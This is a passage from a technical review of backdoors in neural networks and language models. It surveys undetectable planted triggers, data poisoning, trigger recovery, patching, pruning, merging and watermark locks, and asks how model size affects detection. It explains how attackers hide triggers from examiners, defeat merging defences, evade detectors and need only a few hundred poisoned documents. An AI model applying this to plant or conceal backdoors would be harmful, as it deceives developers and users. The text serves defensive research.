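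The attacker's secret is a direction in input space to which the first layer hardly responds. A random layer with no backdoor almost certainly has such directions too, but nobody knows a fast way to find them. The attacker's advantage is knowing one from the start. Even if an examiner with unlimited computing power found one, they couldn't tell whether anyone had planted it.

The ratio of n to m controls both how well the backdoor hides and how powerful it is. The examiner's advantage is at most about √(m/n). The backdoor's strength compares the owner's power with everyone else's. It is the smallest difference in output that anyone else can efficiently achieve between two distinct inputs, divided by the largest difference that remains when the owner uses the secret. Under standard assumptions about lattices, the strength is at least about

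2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)),

where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. A strength above 1 means that the secret gives its owner a real benefit. The following figures take β = 1 and ignore constants and logarithms:

| Input numbers n | First-layer width m | Examiner's advantage | Guaranteed strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.22 | 470 |
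| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.32 | None |
| 784 | 256 | 0.57 | None |

A high input dimension therefore helps the attacker only if the first layer compresses the input heavily. Widening that layer from 100 to 1,000 removes the guaranteed benefit.

The examiner can reach an advantage of about √(m/n) with a very simple test, adding up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. In an honest layer, the total is about mn, with random variation of about √(2mn). A layer with almost no response in one direction has a total about m lower. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the total drops by about 100 from a million, while the random variation is about 1,400. The theorem shows that no other test can do much better.

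The last row of the table matches a network that Bogdanov and colleagues trained on small pictures of clothing. A simple classifier using the network's output was about 89% accurate, so the unusual design can be useful. But the theorem guarantees little at this size, and the researchers did not calculate how detectable the backdoor was.

In a separate test with 100 inputs and between 10 and 30 outputs, the layer's response along the planted direction was at most 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Three other methods found no direction with a response below 0.03. An honest layer of that size would be very unlikely to have a direction with so small a response, so the backdoor is no longer statistically undetectable. The researchers think it may still be computationally undetectable, but they haven't proved it.

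An honest developer could also plant such a secret direction and later use it to prove that they trained the model, because nobody else can find it in a reasonable time.

For language models, Bogdanov and colleagues cite Kalavasis and colleagues (2024), who planted white-box undetectable backdoors using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. It is far too slow for practical use, and the proof requires the clean models to contain obfuscated programs, which ordinary models don't.

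### When learning protects the defender

The theorems so far favour the attacker. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, looked for conditions that favour the defender. In their game, as summarised in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), the attacker chooses a backdoored function from a given class, and the defender has to raise an alarm when the trigger arrives. If an efficient algorithm can learn any function in the class from random examples, an efficient defence exists.

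A simple version of such a defence resembles activation-matched fine-tuning, but compares the models' answers instead of their internal activity. The defender trains a second model to reproduce the suspect model's answers on random inputs, then treats any later disagreement between the two as a warning. This works if the second model gives the ordinary answer to the trigger, which is likely when the trigger is a typical input but less certain when it is unusual.

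Christiano and colleagues also proved that, if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers practically any program that runs in a reasonable time. A defence therefore can't rely only on the model being reasonably small, because an attacker who is free to choose the function could choose an obfuscated one. The result doesn't rule out defending some large neural networks.

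### Why poisoning can't hide a rule behind a secret key

An attacker who only poisons the training data has less freedom, because the model has to learn the trigger condition from examples. Kaneko proved in October 2026 that this requirement removes any cryptographic advantage. Let V(x) be 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker may know V completely, but the model learns about V only from labelled examples (x, V(x)).

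Suppose that training on m such examples produces a model with a working backdoor, meaning it gives the planted response to nearly all triggers and hardly any other inputs. Anyone can then test whether a new input is a trigger by running the model and checking for the planted response. The training procedure is therefore a method for learning V from m examples. A defender with m labelled examples from the same source can run the same procedure and expect the same error rates.

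Poisoning can't install a trigger condition that is too hard for any efficient method to learn. A defender can relearn any condition that poisoning can install, using no more labelled examples than the attacker did. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it can influence the model's weights only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with between 7 billion and 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the trigger condition combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. The attacker and the defender each had 10,000 examples of triggers. The table gives the range across the four models, with 50% for guessing:

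| Trigger condition | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs | Attacker's accuracy on training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% | 90–94% |
| Secret multipliers | 50–51% | 48–51% | 82–87% |

Both conditions depended on a secret, but the defender could relearn the one the attacker could install. The same was true of three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's accuracy was 79% to 90%, and the defender's was 80% to 88%.

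The last column shows that even with secret multipliers, the models had memorised most of their training examples. This counts as a failed backdoor under the theorem, because the attacker can't create new triggers that work. But an attacker who needs only a few fixed triggers could use the memorised ones.

### The defender needs examples of the trigger

Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples, including triggers. In the experiment with lists of numbers, half of all possible inputs were triggers. But when triggers are rare, a random sample of ordinary prompts will probably contain none, and if it did contain one, the defender would still have to recognise it. If a backdoor has only one trigger, relearning the condition is pointless, because a defender who has the necessary example has already found the trigger.

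In some cases, existing search methods can supply the examples. Kaneko built backdoors that required one to ten fixed strings to appear together. He used the search method Piccolo to suggest likely triggers, and labelled each suggestion by checking whether the suspect model gave the planted response. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many. With ten, most runs didn't reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

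The theorem covers only relearning the condition. Detecting that a model has a backdoor, finding one input that triggers it, and removing the backdoor are different tasks, and each could be easier or harder.

The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights. Kaneko mentions Draguns and colleagues (2024), who put cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights this way. A detector unit is also written into the weights, so the theorem gives the defender no guarantee against it. The proofs of white-box undetectability apply to other constructions, so they don't guarantee that the detector unit will stay hidden either. Whether an attacker can hide a single-prompt edit from every efficient examiner who reads the weights remains an open question.

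## Can a trigger be removed, even if it is never found?

A backdoor that provably can't be detected may still be removable. How hard it is to remove depends mostly on whether anyone has seen it work. A defender who has one input that triggers the backdoor can use it to target a repair, but otherwise has to change the model without knowing what the trigger is.

### Working back from one bad answer

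*Patcher* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single user report containing a prompt and the model's harmful answer. The defender has the model's weights and a few hundred clean examples, but doesn't have the training data or know whether a trigger or an ordinary weakness caused the answer. Most of the backdoors in the study switch off a model's refusals, so one trigger works with any harmful request.

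The method begins by looking for the trigger within the reported prompt x. If the harmful answer consists of the tokens t₁, …, t_M, the method computes

L = −Σ log P(tⱼ | x, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁),

which is low when the model considers that answer likely. For each token i in the prompt, it then computes

Sᵢ = |∂L/∂eᵢ|,

where eᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the token as it enters the model. If Sᵢ is high, a slight change to the token would greatly change the probability of the harmful answer. A clustering algorithm splits the tokens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and the method treats the high-scoring group as the trigger. It usually caught more than 90% of the trigger's tokens, although 9% to 19% of the tokens it picked were innocent.

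The defender then inserts the suspected trigger at varying positions in 150 other harmful prompts and trains the model to refuse these prompts both with and without it. Two penalties limit side effects by keeping the model's word probabilities close to their old values on 150 harmless prompts and on the harmful prompts without the trigger.

On Llama 3.1 8B, five kinds of attack succeeded 91% to 99% of the time across four tasks. Patching reduced this to at most 5%, and task accuracy fell by no more than five points. In the main tests the attacker had poisoned half of the fine-tuning data, but patching also worked when the share was 5%.

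The method works less well when parts of it are left out. When Gao and colleagues trained the model to refuse harmful requests but never showed it the trigger, the backdoor still worked 88% to 96% of the time. When they dropped both penalties, the backdoor almost disappeared, but accuracy on a two-choice task fell to 49%, no better than guessing. With ROME, the fact-editing method described earlier, the attacks still worked 91% to 97% of the time.

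### Using an edit against a backdoor

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, had much more success editing image classifiers. Their method needs one picture that contains the trigger and a copy without it. It changes a layer's weights with the same formula as ROME. The key k* is a feature vector that the triggered picture sends into the layer, and the new value v* is the layer's output for the clean copy. The model already handles the clean picture correctly, so the edit only has to redirect the trigger's features to a response the model has learned.

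The best layer to edit varies. To choose one, the method gradually turns the triggered picture into the clean one and measures how much each layer's features contribute to the change in the model's output. The contributions add up to the same total in every layer, so the layers can be compared. The method weights these contributions by the direction in which an edit would act, C⁻¹k*, and edits the layer with the highest score. It repeats this until the model treats the two pictures alike or has lost as much accuracy as the defender allows.

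The table gives accuracy on all test pictures and the attack's success rate, in per cent:

| | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 93.67 | 99.94 | 69.05 | 87.24 |
| Fine-tuned on 1 clean picture | 90.83 | 73.07 | 65.95 | 79.91 |
| Fine-tuned on 20 clean pictures | 91.58 | 13.22 | 68.42 | 21.86 |
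| Last layer edited, 1 pair | 92.93 | 2.57 | 67.87 | 3.01 |
| Chosen layers edited, 1 pair | 93.65 | 1.34 | 66.77 | 1.61 |
| Chosen layers edited, 20 pairs | 93.61 | 0.26 | 68.84 | 0.12 |

It is unclear why this kind of edit worked here when ROME failed on language models. The reason may be that the two pictures differ only in the trigger, so comparing them isolates its features, while a single reported prompt mixes the trigger with everything else the user wrote. The variety of harmful answers can't be the whole explanation, because ROME also failed in tests where the trigger always produced the same fixed phrase.

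### Does one fix cover the trigger's variants?

Gao and colleagues designed several attacks to defeat their own method. Some placed the trigger anywhere in the prompt or scattered line breaks and hash signs through it. Another used a described scenario instead of fixed words, and another worked only for certain harmful topics, such as financial crime. These attacks succeeded 72% to 97% of the time before patching and at most 2% of the time afterwards.

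A model with two independent triggers needed two rounds of patching, because the first round might find only the stronger one. The reported prompt in this test contained both triggers. If it had contained only one, the method could not have located the other.

The image edits also worked on variants of the trigger. Yang and colleagues repaired one model using a single picture with the trigger in the bottom right corner. Attack success fell from nearly 100% to 6.4% for that position and to between 9.0% and 9.5% for three other positions. But they had trained the backdoor on triggers in all four positions, so the network may have learned them as one pattern.

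Some triggers are rules, such as a writing style, that fit an unlimited number of inputs. Kaneko points out that an attacker can produce a new input that fits the rule for every one the defender blocks, so the defender has to recover the rule itself. One report may not be enough to do that, but testers who deliberately attack the model or investigations after an incident can provide more examples.

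### Fine-tuning when nobody has reported anything

The simplest blind remedy is to train the model a little further on clean examples. Choudhary and colleagues tried this on the backdoors they had hidden in image classifiers. They retrained the altered layers for 20 passes over between 390 and 730 clean pictures, about 1% of the size of each training set. The results varied enormously:

| Dataset | Network | Attack success before | Attack success after |
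|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN | Small convolutional | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB | Small convolutional | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 70.8% | 56.2% |

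Fine-tuning can even help hide a backdoor by reversing the drop in accuracy that might have revealed it. One pass of fine-tuning raised the small convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the original 80.2%, while the trigger still worked almost every time. Choudhary and colleagues warn that this recovery creates a false sense of security.

The results are also uneven in language models. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, fine-tuned poisoned versions of Llama 2 7B on 128 clean examples. Three of the four triggers still produced abusive answers 80% to 95% of the time, while the rate for the fourth, a writing style, fell to 2%.

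Their own defence did better. They added four harmless triggers to the training data so that the model would represent all triggers in a similar way, then trained it to ignore the ones they knew. The attackers' triggers then produced abusive answers less than 1% of the time. But this defence requires control over the original training, so it can't help an owner if someone alters the finished model.

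### Pruning and dilution

Pruning deletes parts of a network that seem to do little. As a defence, it relies on the idea that a backdoor's neurons activate only when the trigger is present. The defender runs clean examples through the model and removes the least active neurons. In fine-pruning, the defender then fine-tunes the model to repair any damage.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, try to dilute the backdoor instead. Their defender gave a pretrained model to an outside company for fine-tuning and doesn't trust what came back. The defender still has the pretrained model, so they fine-tune it themselves on about 10% of the data and merge the result with the suspect model. In the simplest kind of merge, each weight becomes

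merged weight = t × clean weight + (1 − t) × suspect weight,

where t is between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues mainly use a variant that moves along an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. They also add dictionary definitions of the prompt's keywords to the prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

The most relevant tests for a weight edit used backdoors that the researchers planted by editing, with ROME, MEMIT and a similar method, BadEdit. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on Llama 2 7B when the model had to name the emotion in a short message. The last row shows a poisoning attack that needs several trigger words at once.

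| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Pruning (Wanda) | Fine-pruning | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEdit | 100% | 8.7% | 43.5% | 38.1% | 5.2% |
| ROME | 99.0% | 5.2% | 79.6% | 15.1% | 3.6% |
| MEMIT | 100% | 3.8% | 77.8% | 26.2% | 4.2% |
| Poisoning, several triggers | 100% | 100% | 54.7% | 14.0% | 3.1% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the edited backdoors but had no effect on the poisoned one. It also took more than 150 minutes, compared with 20 to 35 for Lethe. Almost all of Lethe's effect came from the merge. With the definitions alone, the poisoning attack still worked 98% of the time.

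Merging changed the accuracy of models without a backdoor by less than one point. An attacker who expects a merge can subtract a clean model's weights in advance. When Chen and colleagues tested this on five models, the attack succeeded 9% to 15% of the time after merging. That is more often than when the attacker doesn't prepare for the merge, but far less than the 71% to 100% without any defence.

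### Repairing answers without looking for the backdoor

None of these blind methods is guaranteed to remove a backdoor. But Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that removal can be guaranteed for some tasks, even if the backdoor is undetectable. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

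The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, use P to compute x + u and y − u, and then use P to add the two results. The chance that P makes an error in at least one of these three steps is at most 45%, so the final answer is right more often than not. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which inputs P gets wrong.

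For machine learning, Goldwasser and colleagues treat any model that is accurate on average as possibly sabotaged on particular inputs. They don't examine its weights. They assume that the real task is close to a function of a known type and that the inputs follow a known distribution.

One result covers tasks that are close to linear. To estimate the correct output for a suspicious input x*, the defender draws two random points that lie on a straight line with x*, queries the model on both, and extends the line through the two outputs to x*. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the estimates. Each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the input space, so it is very unlikely to be a trigger. The number of queries doesn't depend on the dimension n, and the method needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch requires a number of labelled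 examples proportional to n.

High dimension makes this repair less accurate. Suppose the inputs fill a ball of radius 1 and x* is at its centre. Almost all the volume is near the surface, so both random points are nearly at distance 1 from x* but only about 1/n apart. Extending a line that far from two points so close together multiplies any error in the model's answers by roughly 2n. The theorem allows for a factor of 20n, so in 100 dimensions, guaranteeing that the repaired answer is within 0.1 requires the model to be accurate to 0.00005 on most inputs. If the real data contain only random, non-malicious noise, a more elaborate version reduces the factor's growth to about n^0.9. For polynomials of degree d, the factor is about (nd²)^d, or 160,000 for d = 2 and n = 100, ignoring constants.

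Another result shows how to build a whole clean model rather than repairing one answer at a time. It applies when the inputs are yes-or-no values and a few strong patterns describe the task, as with shallow decision trees. With each input written as +1 or −1, a pattern is the product of some of the inputs, and its strength is the average of that product times the correct answer. If the answers are also +1 or −1, changing a fraction p of them changes a pattern's strength by at most 2p, so a rare trigger can't hide a strong pattern. The defender finds the strong patterns by querying the suspect model, then measures their strengths again on clean data to build the clean model.

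Nobody has shown that language models or modern image classifiers perform these types of tasks, and real prompts don't follow a simple known distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach might eventually work on real systems.

### What happens to a single-neuron trigger and the owner's corrections?

No study has tested these methods on a detector unit that responds to one prompt, or measured how they affect an owner's earlier corrections. The effects below are inferences from how each method works.

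If someone reports the trigger, removal should be easy. The defender can run the reported prompt, look for a neuron that is active on it but silent on thousands of others, then delete this detector and check whether the bad answer goes away. The owner's corrections would remain because they are in other neurons. Patcher is less suitable because the trigger is the whole prompt, and a few of its words would not set off the detector in other prompts. Deleting one detector leaves any others in place. Sutton and colleagues fitted 10,000 corrections into a single layer with hardly any interference, so an attacker could plant many triggers too, although the first one found would show the defender what to look for.

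Without a report, fine-tuning probably can't change the detector directly, because a ReLU unit that outputs zero on every clean example adds nothing to the gradient. Training could still disable the detector by changing earlier layers, since a small shift in the trigger's feature vector would move it outside the detector's narrow range, and the owner's corrections would fail in the same way.

Pruning looks much more promising than its results on language models suggest. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, and a detector unit, unlike a ROME or MEMIT edit, is a single neuron of this kind. Fine-pruning would also remove the owner's detector units unless the owner exempts them, which is easy if the owner has kept a record of the corrected neurons.

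A merge would weaken the detector without making it less selective. With t = ½, the unit's response to the trigger falls from 50 to about 25. The column that turns this response into the planted answer is also halved, so the total effect is about a quarter of the original. Whether that still changes the answer depends on how much stronger than necessary the attacker made the original effect. A correction that overwrote a neuron would be weakened by the same proportion.

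Adding definitions to the prompt did little against the backdoors Chen and colleagues tested, because the trigger words were still there. It might work much better against a detector that responds to the feature vector of one exact prompt, since the extra text would probably move that vector out of the detector's range. Random rewording would be safer, because an attacker who knew which definitions the owner adds could build the detector for the expanded prompt. Both methods would also stop the owner's narrow corrections from working, unless the owner had built them for the changed prompts.

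Removal without detection guarantees that the repaired answers will be essentially the same whichever accurate model the defender starts from. A model with a few rare corrections and the same model without them are both accurate, so the procedure gives nearly the same answers for both. It therefore can't preserve a correction to a single input, for the same reason that it can't preserve a trigger.

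The owner can at least reinstall lost corrections if they have kept the prompts and the right answers. They would have to compute new detectors if the cleaning has changed the model's feature vectors. Huang and colleagues reported 7 to 19 seconds per edit for a much smaller model. At that rate, 10,000 corrections would take between 19 and 53 hours.

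## Who gains more as the dimension grows?

In the 2024 theorems by Sutton and colleagues on language models, adding two dimensions halves the upper limit on false activations, whether the model's owner or an attacker installs the detector. But owners and attackers need different things from a detector, and only some of these differences grow with the dimension.

### What each side needs

An attacker may need only one working trigger, while an owner may need thousands of corrections. The limits for separate detectors add up, so for 10,000 corrections to be as safe as one, the limit for each must be 10,000 times lower. That takes about 27 extra dimensions, because 10,000 is just over 13 doublings and each doubling takes two dimensions. The attacker's advantage is therefore a fixed number of dimensions, which matters less as the total rises. A false activation also does less harm to the owner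 than to the attacker. It gives one user a wrong answer, which the owner can fix, but it may expose an attacker who no longer has access to the model.

The freedom to choose a trigger, however, becomes more useful as the dimension grows. Tyukin and colleagues note that an attacker with a list of possible target images can build a trigger for each and keep the one whose feature vector lands closest to the intended point. With the settings of their 200-dimensional example, reducing the relative error from 0.10 to zero lowers the limit on accidental activation by a given test image by a factor of about 900. In 20 dimensions, the same formula gives a factor of only about 2.5. An owner doesn't have this choice, because they have to fix whichever errors turn up.

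Most owners also want a correction to cover paraphrases, which an attacker doesn't need, and high dimension allows this wider coverage. Suppose that feature vectors point in uniformly random directions and the owner accepts one false activation per million unrelated prompts. The bound exp(−nt²/2) then allows the detector to cover every prompt within 42 degrees of its target in 50 dimensions, 68 degrees in 200 dimensions and 80 degrees in 1,000. The usable angle is much smaller for real prompts, since the guarantee for language models was already weak at 18 degrees, and a wider detector also picks up different questions with similar wording.

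The owner's strongest advantage, a trusted copy to compare with the suspect model, doesn't depend on dimension. The owner can also inspect the model again whenever someone invents a better method, while an attacker usually can't change the weights after release.

Khilar's experiments suggest how inspecting a model again could help. Some attackers in the study evaded the detection method by training their models to score low on it. In all eight of these models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places in the network that the method reads, but the method missed it because other tokens scored higher elsewhere. A later method might be able to use the remaining signal, though a defender wouldn't know in advance which place to trust.

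### Hidden triggers that protect the owner

A model's owner can also benefit from a hidden trigger. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses detector units to protect image models against theft. A stain, or watermark, is a secret response that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy. A lock makes a model perform badly unless the picture contains a secret patch.

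To build a correction, one starts with an input and computes the detector's weights from it. For stains and locks, the researchers reverse this order. They draw the weights at random, then gradually adjust an image until it activates the detector strongly. For a lock, they also add a disruptive signal to a later part of the model, and the detector cancels that signal when the patch is present. Neither method needs training data or retraining, so an owner can easily give each customer a copy with a different mark.

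The number of distinguishable marks grows exponentially with the dimension, because random directions are nearly perpendicular. Suppose two marks clash when their inner product is above 0.5, and we want fewer than 0.01 clashes on average. The same exponential bound allows about 420 customers in 128 dimensions and about 11 trillion in 512. These figures use the ambient dimension, because the owner draws directions from the whole space, including parts where ordinary pictures never fall.

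### How often does a mark respond to ordinary pictures?

The first of two guarantees in the paper covers a randomly drawn detector. Let x be the feature vector of an ordinary input, μ the average feature vector and V the total variance of all the coordinates. For a random weight vector w of length 1 and any threshold Δ above |μ|, the probability that w·x exceeds Δ is at most about

V / (d(Δ − |μ|)²).

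The proof starts with the variance of w·x, which is typically V/d because a random direction has 1/d of the total variance on average. By Chebyshev's inequality, a quantity differs from its average by more than A with probability at most its variance divided by A². The average of w·x is at most |μ|, so a false activation requires w·x to differ from its average by more than Δ − |μ|.

For V = 1, μ = 0 and Δ = 0.5, the limit falls from 0.78% in 512 dimensions to 0.087% in 4,608. It falls much more slowly than the exponential guarantees for other detectors, because Chebyshev's inequality relies on very few assumptions about the data. If each new coordinate varies as much as the old ones, V grows in proportion to d and the limit doesn't fall at all for a given Δ.

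The theorem favours a wide layer in which the data vary along only a few directions, which means they have low intrinsic dimension. This seems to conflict with the 2024 theorems on language models, where detectors are more selective if the data fill many dimensions. The results differ because a random detector can point away from nearly all the data, and the owner can then search for an unusual image that activates it. A detector that corrects an ordinary prompt has to point towards the data. Low intrinsic dimension can therefore make corrections less selective without doing the same to every kind of hidden trigger.

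The second guarantee applies to one particular detector and depends on observations instead of geometry. If none of m independent ordinary inputs activates the detector, the upper limit on how often ordinary inputs activate it depends only on m, not on the dimension. This limit is about 4.3% for 2,000 inputs and 0.23% for a million. An unusually unrepresentative sample could still make it too low.

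Sutton and colleagues tested marks in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and two object detectors, SSDLite and Faster-RCNN. They drew 50 random marks per layer for the classifiers and 40 for the detectors. No ordinary image activated a mark more strongly than its trigger did. This test is lenient because a weaker activation could still affect the model's output if the threshold were low. In another image classifier, Swin-b, the marks reduced accuracy by 0.55% on average.

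Locks were harder to place. Early layers could have too few dimensions for a reliable detector. A detector in a late layer needed a larger patch, which could cover useful parts of the image.

A thief who wants to remove a mark faces the same problem as a defender who wants to remove a backdoor. Pruning can delete a detector that doesn't activate on ordinary pictures. But the researchers can instead add the detector's weights to those of a working neuron, which is always active, and removing that neuron may harm the model. Pruning a lock's detector leaves the model locked, so it doesn't help the thief. The marks and locks survived standard pruning and fine-tuning with fairly small changes in the detector's response. The researchers say that even a lightly disguised lock is hard to find in the weights, but they base this on their own experience, not on a measured comparison of search methods.

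Anyone with access to the weights can add a mark as easily as the owner can, so a mark alone can't prove who trained a model. An owner would need other evidence, such as a dated record of the original file.

Marks and locks suggest that high dimension mainly helps whoever can choose the trigger. An owner can choose it when marking a model but not when correcting an error.

### Fewer dimensions on handwritten digits

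Tyukin and colleagues tested whether a lower feature dimension makes stealth attacks harder. They used the same kind of small digit classifier as in their other MNIST experiments. For each target picture, they made 5,000 noisy copies and found the directions in which the copies' feature vectors varied most. They restricted the attack to the top 30% of these directions.

They also varied the displacement, the distance in feature space between the trigger and the picture it is meant to resemble. They measured it as a fraction of the radius of a ball containing the test data.

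| Features available to the attack | Displacement | Successes with an added neuron | Successes with a replaced neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| All active features | 1/3 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Top 30% of directions | 1/3 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Top 30% of directions | 2/3 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

Reducing the dimension roughly halved the success rate, but doubling the displacement restored it. For a perfectly placed trigger, the share of directions that a given test picture makes dangerous shrinks with the dimension n roughly like (1 − c²)^(n/2), where c is 0.9 times the displacement. Doubling the displacement raises c from 0.3 to 0.6, which makes the exponential rate of shrinkage 4.7 times as large. The attacker can therefore lose almost four fifths of the dimensions and keep about the same guarantee, and in this test they lost about 70%. However, the larger displacement also makes the trigger's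 features differ more from those of the target picture.

In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the width of the layer in which the attacker replaces a neuron. They trained 100 networks at each of five widths (400, 100, 75, 25 and 10 neurons). In each network, they tested the effect of removing the most redundant neuron, the one with the smallest outgoing weights.

Removing this neuron changed no answers on the test set in over 90% of the networks with 400 neurons and over 60% of those with 10. An attacker willing to change up to 0.3% of the test answers, or about seven pictures, could have found a suitable neuron in every network with 100 or 400 neurons. Removing a badly chosen neuron could do much more visible damage in the narrower networks.

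The dimension of the feature vectors stayed the same in this second experiment, because the layer still received 200 numbers. The width determined only how many neurons the attacker could choose from, and an attacker who can add a neuron doesn't need a redundant one.

### What does "larger" mean?

A larger model can have more weights, wider layers or feature vectors with a higher intrinsic dimension, and these don't always increase together. Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B each have about a billion weights, but Llama has 16 layers and feature vectors of 2,048 numbers, while Gemma has 26 layers and feature vectors of 1,152. Intrinsic dimension can also vary greatly between layers of the same width, as it did in the language models tested in 2024.

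Most experiments on model size compare models by their number of weights and don't measure intrinsic dimension. They can show whether backdoors become harder to find or easier to plant in larger models, but not whether the geometry of detector units is the reason.

### Are backdoors harder to find in larger models?

The sharpest reported fall in detection comes from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*. A LoRA adapter is a small file of weight changes that a user adds to a base model. The study trained adapters that classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model, and poisoned most of them so that a trigger phrase made any prompt count as harmless. It then computed simple statistics from the weight changes, without running the model. The table shows how well four of these statistics separated poisoned adapters from clean ones, measured by AUROC (0.5 is guessing):

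| Statistic | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the size of the changes across weight tables | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.56 |
| Average size, all tables | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average size, feed-forward tables | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Average size, attention tables | 0.900 | 0.605 | 1.000 |

In the smaller Qwen model, poisoning shifted the first statistic by 4.2 times its standard deviation among clean adapters. In the larger one, the shift was 0.26 standard deviations, and the random starting point of training had more effect than the poisoning.

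However, the comparison between the Qwen models relies on only four clean adapters for each, and their poisoned adapters differ too. Many of the 7B adapters had ten or fewer poisoned examples, while nearly all of the 1.5B adapters had at least 15. The number of poisoned examples can't explain the whole difference between the models, because the three 7B adapters with 15 poisoned examples had the same average on the first statistic as the clean ones. The Llama results show that the base model matters as well as its size. The statistic that worked best on the smaller Qwen model nearly failed on Llama, while the other three perfectly separated Llama's three poisoned adapters from three clean ones.

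Running the model worked better. The study put various phrases in front of prompts and looked for ones that changed the answers unusually often. In one test, a threshold chosen on the 1.5B model flagged all six poisoned 7B adapters but not the clean one. The test included phrases closely related to the trigger, though not the trigger itself, so detection was easier than in a blind search.

Reese and colleagues report a similar trend for weight analysis in the TrojAI programme. In one comparison with the same dataset and type of trigger, detection accuracy fell as the models grew. They suggest that a large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes, whereas a small network needs larger changes that are easier to notice. They also warn that other factors may contribute. Larger models provide more statistics for the classifier to learn from, so it needs more examples, and different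 network designs are hard to compare. Trigger inversion compared especially well with other methods in later rounds, when the models were larger.

Other results point the opposite way. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) compared Gemma models with 270 million and 1 billion weights. For one kind of backdoor, the scores of clean and poisoned models overlapped at the smaller size. At the larger size, the backdoor stood out about twice as much, and a threshold chosen on the small model separated the two groups. But another rule in the study, also with a threshold chosen on the small model, wrongly flagged 17 of 27 clean updates to the larger model.

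The choice of detection method matters for image classifiers too. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), the BARBIE detector became less accurate as networks grew, though the researchers used the same number of search steps for every network. The paper's own detector, HTell, found 93.75% of backdoored ResNet18 models, 100% of ResNet34 models and 91.67% of the still larger ResNet50 models.

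Model size should affect a detector unit less than a backdoor that training has spread through the network, because the detector's input weights belong to one neuron however large the model is. In the earlier example with 4,096 numbers, the detector's row of weights was about 120 times as long as an ordinary row. In a layer four times as wide, it could be half as long, which would still be about 60 times the length of an ordinary row if ordinary rows stayed the same length.

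### Do larger models need more poisoned examples?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a fixed number of poisoned documents has about as much effect on larger language models as on smaller ones, even though larger models usually train on more text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

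About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger at every model size, while 100 were too few. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned share fell from 0.0035% to 0.00016%. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

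This favours the attacker, who needs no more documents for a larger model, while the developer has to search far more data to find them. Other studies suggest that attacks may become easier as models grow. In the adapter study, five poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked 58% of the time in the 7B Qwen model but never in the 1.5B one. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted backdoors in AI agents and found that success rose steadily as model size increased from 0.6 billion to 4 billion weights.

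The largest model in these three studies had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the largest current models. The backdoors were also simple, and one that switched the model's language from English to German slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training the model on clean text.

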